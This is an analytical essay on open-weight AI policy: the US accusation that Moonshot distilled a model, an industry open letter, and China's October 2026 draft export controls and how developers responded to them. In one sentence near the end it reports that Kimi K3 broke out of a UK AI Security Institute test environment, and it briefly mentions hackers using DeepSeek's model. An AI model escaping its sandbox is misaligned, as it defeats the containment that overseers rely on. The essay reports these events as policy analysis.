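On 22 July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, five days before the company was due to publish Kimi K3's weights. Potential US sanctions were still among the uncertainties facing Chinese developers in October, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Export law would do little to help the US government keep Chinese models out, because it governs what leaves the country. The government would have to forbid Americans to deal with the developers or to use the models.

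Two days after the accusation, more than 200 companies and organisations signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models, give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and pay for shared datasets and testing tools. They also defended distillation as a widely used technique that lawmakers should not restrict in general, and called for targeted legal and commercial measures against companies that unlawfully extract value from closed models.

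The letter's best argument concerns security. The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find weaknesses and rehearse their responses. They add that closed models can be breached or can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If most organisations depend on a few such models, one failure affects them all. The signatories also argue that a business can save money by using a small open model for routine work and paying frontier prices only for the problems that need it.

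Many of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the computers that customers use to run open models, and Nvidia and AMD sell the chips. Shivam makes this point about Nvidia, which founded two alliances for open AI in 2026. OpenAI, Google and Meta could sign without giving up much, because the letter includes no call for any company to publish its best model.

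The letter does not mention China, but Chinese laboratories provide practically all up-to-date open language models, according to *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, a Transpacifica article by Stanford researcher Graham Webster. American companies that sell or use open models would lose many of their best options if the government restricted Chinese ones. The signatories wrote about American leadership, but in the short run they were also protecting their access to Chinese models.

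Anthropic was the most prominent American developer missing from the list. Its practice is a good answer to the argument about defenders. In April 2026 it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work, but kept the model out of general release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Those defenders could start repairing their systems before attackers had a comparable tool, whereas an open release gives the model to both groups on the same day.

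Evidence of misuse also supports some caution. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, as Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg the next month. The finding is consistent with the July letter, whose signatories, including CrowdStrike, expected attackers to use AI. But it shows that the harm from open release is no longer hypothetical.

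Selective access also has drawbacks. The developer decides who counts as a defender, and a small software company or a foreign hospital is unlikely to be chosen. The selected organisations' head start is short, perhaps four to seven months, which is how far the UK AI Security Institute estimates open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it earns its money from closed models and Chinese competitors offer lower prices and weights that customers can keep.

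The two positions are compatible for many models. As the signatories argue, once attackers can obtain a given level of ability anyway, withholding another model of that level mostly hurts defenders and ordinary users. But when a model has new offensive abilities, limiting access to selected users for a few months may prevent real damage. Restrictions based on a developer's nationality would not separate these cases, since they would cover a weak Chinese model and miss a dangerous American one.

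### Alibaba, Xi Jinping and the Commerce Ministry

Chinese developers had their own commercial reasons for openness. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that they were close behind the American leaders and published their weights and designs to win trust. They gave up revenue but gained users around the world and a recognised name.

Alibaba was an early exception, having kept its best model proprietary for the first time by April 2026, according to Transpacifica. Webster attributed the decision to business strategy, although some observers had wondered whether the company was anticipating a government policy. Webster's reason was that DeepSeek then released V4 openly and Moonshot and Z.AI also published new models, whereas a government that wanted to stop open releases would probably not have stopped only Alibaba. Alibaba can also sell access to a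 closed model through its large cloud service, which smaller developers would find harder to do on the same scale.

In July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had led meetings with leading developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, about limiting foreign access to their models. Reuters cited three people familiar with the talks. Two of them said the participants had discussed limits on both closed and more open models, and that the limits might apply only to future models. It was unclear whether or when the limits would take effect.

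Webster suggested two signs of official pressure. A developer that had published its best models might start releasing only closed ones, or open models might come with limits that the government had required. He thought companies might remove already published models from their own pages as a formality, but that this would have no practical effect.

Later in July, Xi Jinping said at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". His speech made an outright Chinese ban on open release less likely, but he did not promise that developers could publish every model. His general support for openness was compatible with the licensing system that the Commerce Ministry proposed three months later.

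### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three concerned AI, and the rest concerned biomedicine and solar power. The government has revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001. According to The Straits Times, it added algorithms in 2020, after Donald Trump's first administration had told TikTok to sell its American business to a US buyer or face a ban.

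Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three thresholds for large models. A company would need a licence to export a model's core technology if the model meets any one of them:

- Its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

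The draft also restricts exports based on training data. It bans exports of models trained on China's "core data" and requires a licence for those trained on "important data", which broadly means information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Akin and the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) both treat this data test as independent of the others. The Straits Times described a much narrower restriction, applying only to models that were trained on important data and also passed the size or ranking threshold.

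Jincheng Tongda & Neal also describe an exemption for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the data used. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens could include up to 15 billion tokens of important data. The developer would also have to show that it had taken precautions, that the important data had not substantially improved its ability to develop core technologies in the relevant field, and that the model does not reproduce the data.

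The thresholds cover different models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it exceeds the limit on size. According to The Straits Times, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max does too. K3 may still fall below the limit on training compute, because only the active parameters of a mixture of experts count in the *6ND* rule. If 5% of K3's parameters (140 billion) are active, Moonshot would have had to train it on about 119 trillion tokens (10²⁶ / (6 × 140 billion)) to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Meta trained its 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 model on about 22 trillion. A control that used only the American compute threshold could have failed to cover K3, the largest open-weight model of its day.

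The ranking threshold can also apply to smaller models, but it changes constantly. The same weights might need a licence in July but not in December, after ten better models have come out. A company could in principle avoid the requirement by waiting, although the model would then be worth less to its customers.

The Chinese draft also covers much more than finished weights. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, it includes important checkpoints, source code, architecture, and techniques for training a model or running it faster. The American rule controlled weights but added no similar control on training methods. The Chinese draft comes closer to covering everything a foreign developer would need to build a comparable model.

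Whether a company needs a licence depends on how it offers the model abroad. The table shows the proposed treatment of a restricted model.

| What the company does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Runs the model in China and sells access through an API, app or website | No licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on customers' phones or computers | No licence, though the ministry has not fully defined "lightweight" |
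| Runs the model in its own data centre abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Gives the full weights to a foreign customer | Licence |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Licence, which may be automatic; no controls once the weights are public |

API access is exempt because the foreign customer never receives the technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reported this exemption. Jincheng Tongda & Neal add that it would not cover model files or controlled documents that a company supplied with the service.

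The proposed controls would not cover technology that an open release or academic paper has already made public. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry promises automatic licences for new open releases, so the export could go ahead as soon as the company files. The government would therefore learn of a restricted model's release beforehand and could legally stop it, even if it normally gave permission.

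Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the *South China Morning Post* that it was unclear what immediate clearance would mean. Shivam also cites Colville's warning that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies that want to offer Chinese open-weight models. The exemption for public technology should limit this problem, because a cloud company can download published weights itself. It would still face a delay if it needed the files before release to offer the model on the first day.

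The Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke argued in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the supply of open models, but was not doing so. The draft supports her interpretation, because the government could restrict open release without a new law by no longer granting some of the licences automatically.

The ministry gave security as its main reason, saying that non-state groups could use some of the listed technologies to attack critical infrastructure. It also said the changes did not target any country. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the proposal was "more than routine maintenance", since it covers three industries in which China has a growing advantage. The details of the draft fit both explanations. A ban on tools that write malicious code is a plausible security measure, but a top-ten ranking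 identifies commercially valuable models whether or not they are dangerous.

### What is already in force

One part of the announcement, the registration requirement, took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before they export any listed technology, and the requirement also covers exports that were already under way. Companies must judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list, according to ITHome's transcript of the ministry's answers. Registration applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses its use there or comes under foreign control.

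ChinaTalk found no precedent for such interim registration in earlier revisions of the catalogue. It interprets the step as a way to gather data before the government decides what to license. Officials also have to work out what counts as exporting an AI model, since a model is not a physical item.

So far, registration does not seem to have stopped open releases. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relayed a claim from a social-media account of China's state broadcaster that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The broadcaster has an interest in making the system look painless, but it would be easy to check whether the two companies' models are available.

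The public consultation closed on 15 November. Five days later, Akin wrote that the scope of the controlled technologies and of the activities companies must register was still unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still described the additions as a proposal, so the proposed bans and licences had apparently not taken effect by then, although companies still had to register.

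### How Chinese developers changed their releases

By mid-November, several Chinese companies had become more cautious about what they published. Ding and Anderson linked the changes to the October draft, but some of the companies had started earlier.

| Developer | What it did | Timing | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights | After the draft, but it had first withheld a top model by April | Business strategy, possibly reinforced by the draft |
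| Tencent | Reduced the cyber abilities of Hy4 before release | November, after the draft | Official pressure, concern about misuse, or both |
| Moonshot | Did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reported in November | Official pressure, concern about misuse, or both |
| Z.AI | Reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations of flaws in their systems before publishing the weights | August, before the draft but after the ministry's meetings | Concern about misuse, possibly with official encouragement |

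Alibaba's decision is the weakest evidence of government pressure, because the company had closed its best model months before the draft. It also had more to lose by publishing. In September it announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters, which very few people could run even if they downloaded them. The draft may have given Alibaba one more reason to sell access, since an API avoids the licensing system.

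The changes at Tencent and Moonshot fit the draft more closely, which would ban the export of certain AI tools that write malicious code and evade detection. Automatic licences would be available only for restricted technologies, so a company could not count on one if officials put its model in the banned category. Removing offensive abilities before release reduces that risk, and little is lost because most customers do not need them.

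But the companies also had their own reasons. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong that models would soon reach "a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, although it did not try to enter other companies' websites. A developer that sells to foreign businesses has reason to avoid a reputation for helping hackers. American companies, which were not subject to Chinese rules, were also limiting access to their most capable cyber models.

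No published order shows that officials told Tencent or Moonshot what to remove. The companies could be responding to the draft, to private advice from the ministry or to the same security incidents that worried officials. If developers with no plans to export their models made similar changes, official export pressure would be a less likely explanation.

For foreign developers, the changes so far are modest. They can still get the design and most of the general ability of the models that Chinese companies publish, but they can no longer assume that such a model has every ability its developer could have given it. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material about cyberattacks from the training data was a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". A group with the weights and enough expertise can still train the model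 on attack material. The knowledge needed to attack software also overlaps with ordinary programming, so a developer can't remove all of it without making the model worse at writing code.

### Why weights are hard to control

An export rule can stop a developer from publishing weights, but it can do very little once they are published. K3 is about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which someone with a 10-gigabit connection can download in about 37 minutes. Both governments accepted this limit when they exempted published models. Even a rule that blocks new releases leaves foreign developers with all the earlier models. Open-weight models lag the frontier by about four months, so the earlier models would remain close to it at first and fall behind if no new ones appeared.

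The two governments also had to decide where a model comes from. Xinhua reported the Chinese Commerce Ministry's spokesman as saying that the main test in the Chinese draft is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to another country. Under this test, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary might never export a model's weights if it trained the model in a data centre abroad and kept the weights there. The company would still have to register if it sent controlled code or training methods out of China for the project. BIS had tried to deal with the equivalent problem by covering some foreign models trained on chips made with American technology.

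Officials may also find the thresholds hard to check. They can count a model's parameters if they have its files, but they cannot tell from the weights how many operations its training took. A company could underreport that number, and investigators would need its training logs or electricity records to disprove it. A developer could also shrink a model to just under two trillion parameters, though the ranking threshold might still cover it.

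Published papers are an even larger gap. Strong laboratories learned more about training from DeepSeek's paper on R1 and Meta's on Llama 3 than they could from the weights, and both papers are now permanently public. The Chinese draft covers architecture and training techniques but exempts what companies have already published. It is less clear how officials would treat a new paper on a restricted model. Requiring a licence for each one would slow the research exchange that the ministry says it wants to encourage. American companies have kept far more from foreign readers by choosing not to publish than the 2025 rule would have.

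A control on weights also does nothing about staff who change jobs. Yao worked for OpenAI before he joined Tencent, and he could bring a general understanding of what works in a leading laboratory without bringing any files. The Chinese registration requirement applies if a foreign company buys a Chinese developer, but it has no provision for engineers who take jobs abroad. A government could restrict such moves by other means, but this would make its own laboratories less attractive to good researchers.

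The Chinese draft would leave API access open, so foreign competitors could distil closed Chinese models, as Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing with Claude. Anthropic's experience suggests that closing those competitors' accounts would not stop them for long.

For the Chinese government, however, APIs have an advantage over released weights because a model that runs in China stays under the control of a Chinese company, which can cut off a foreign customer or an entire country in a day. If more developers follow Alibaba, foreign users may have to rely on services that Beijing could order those companies to suspend, instead of having their own copies of the models.
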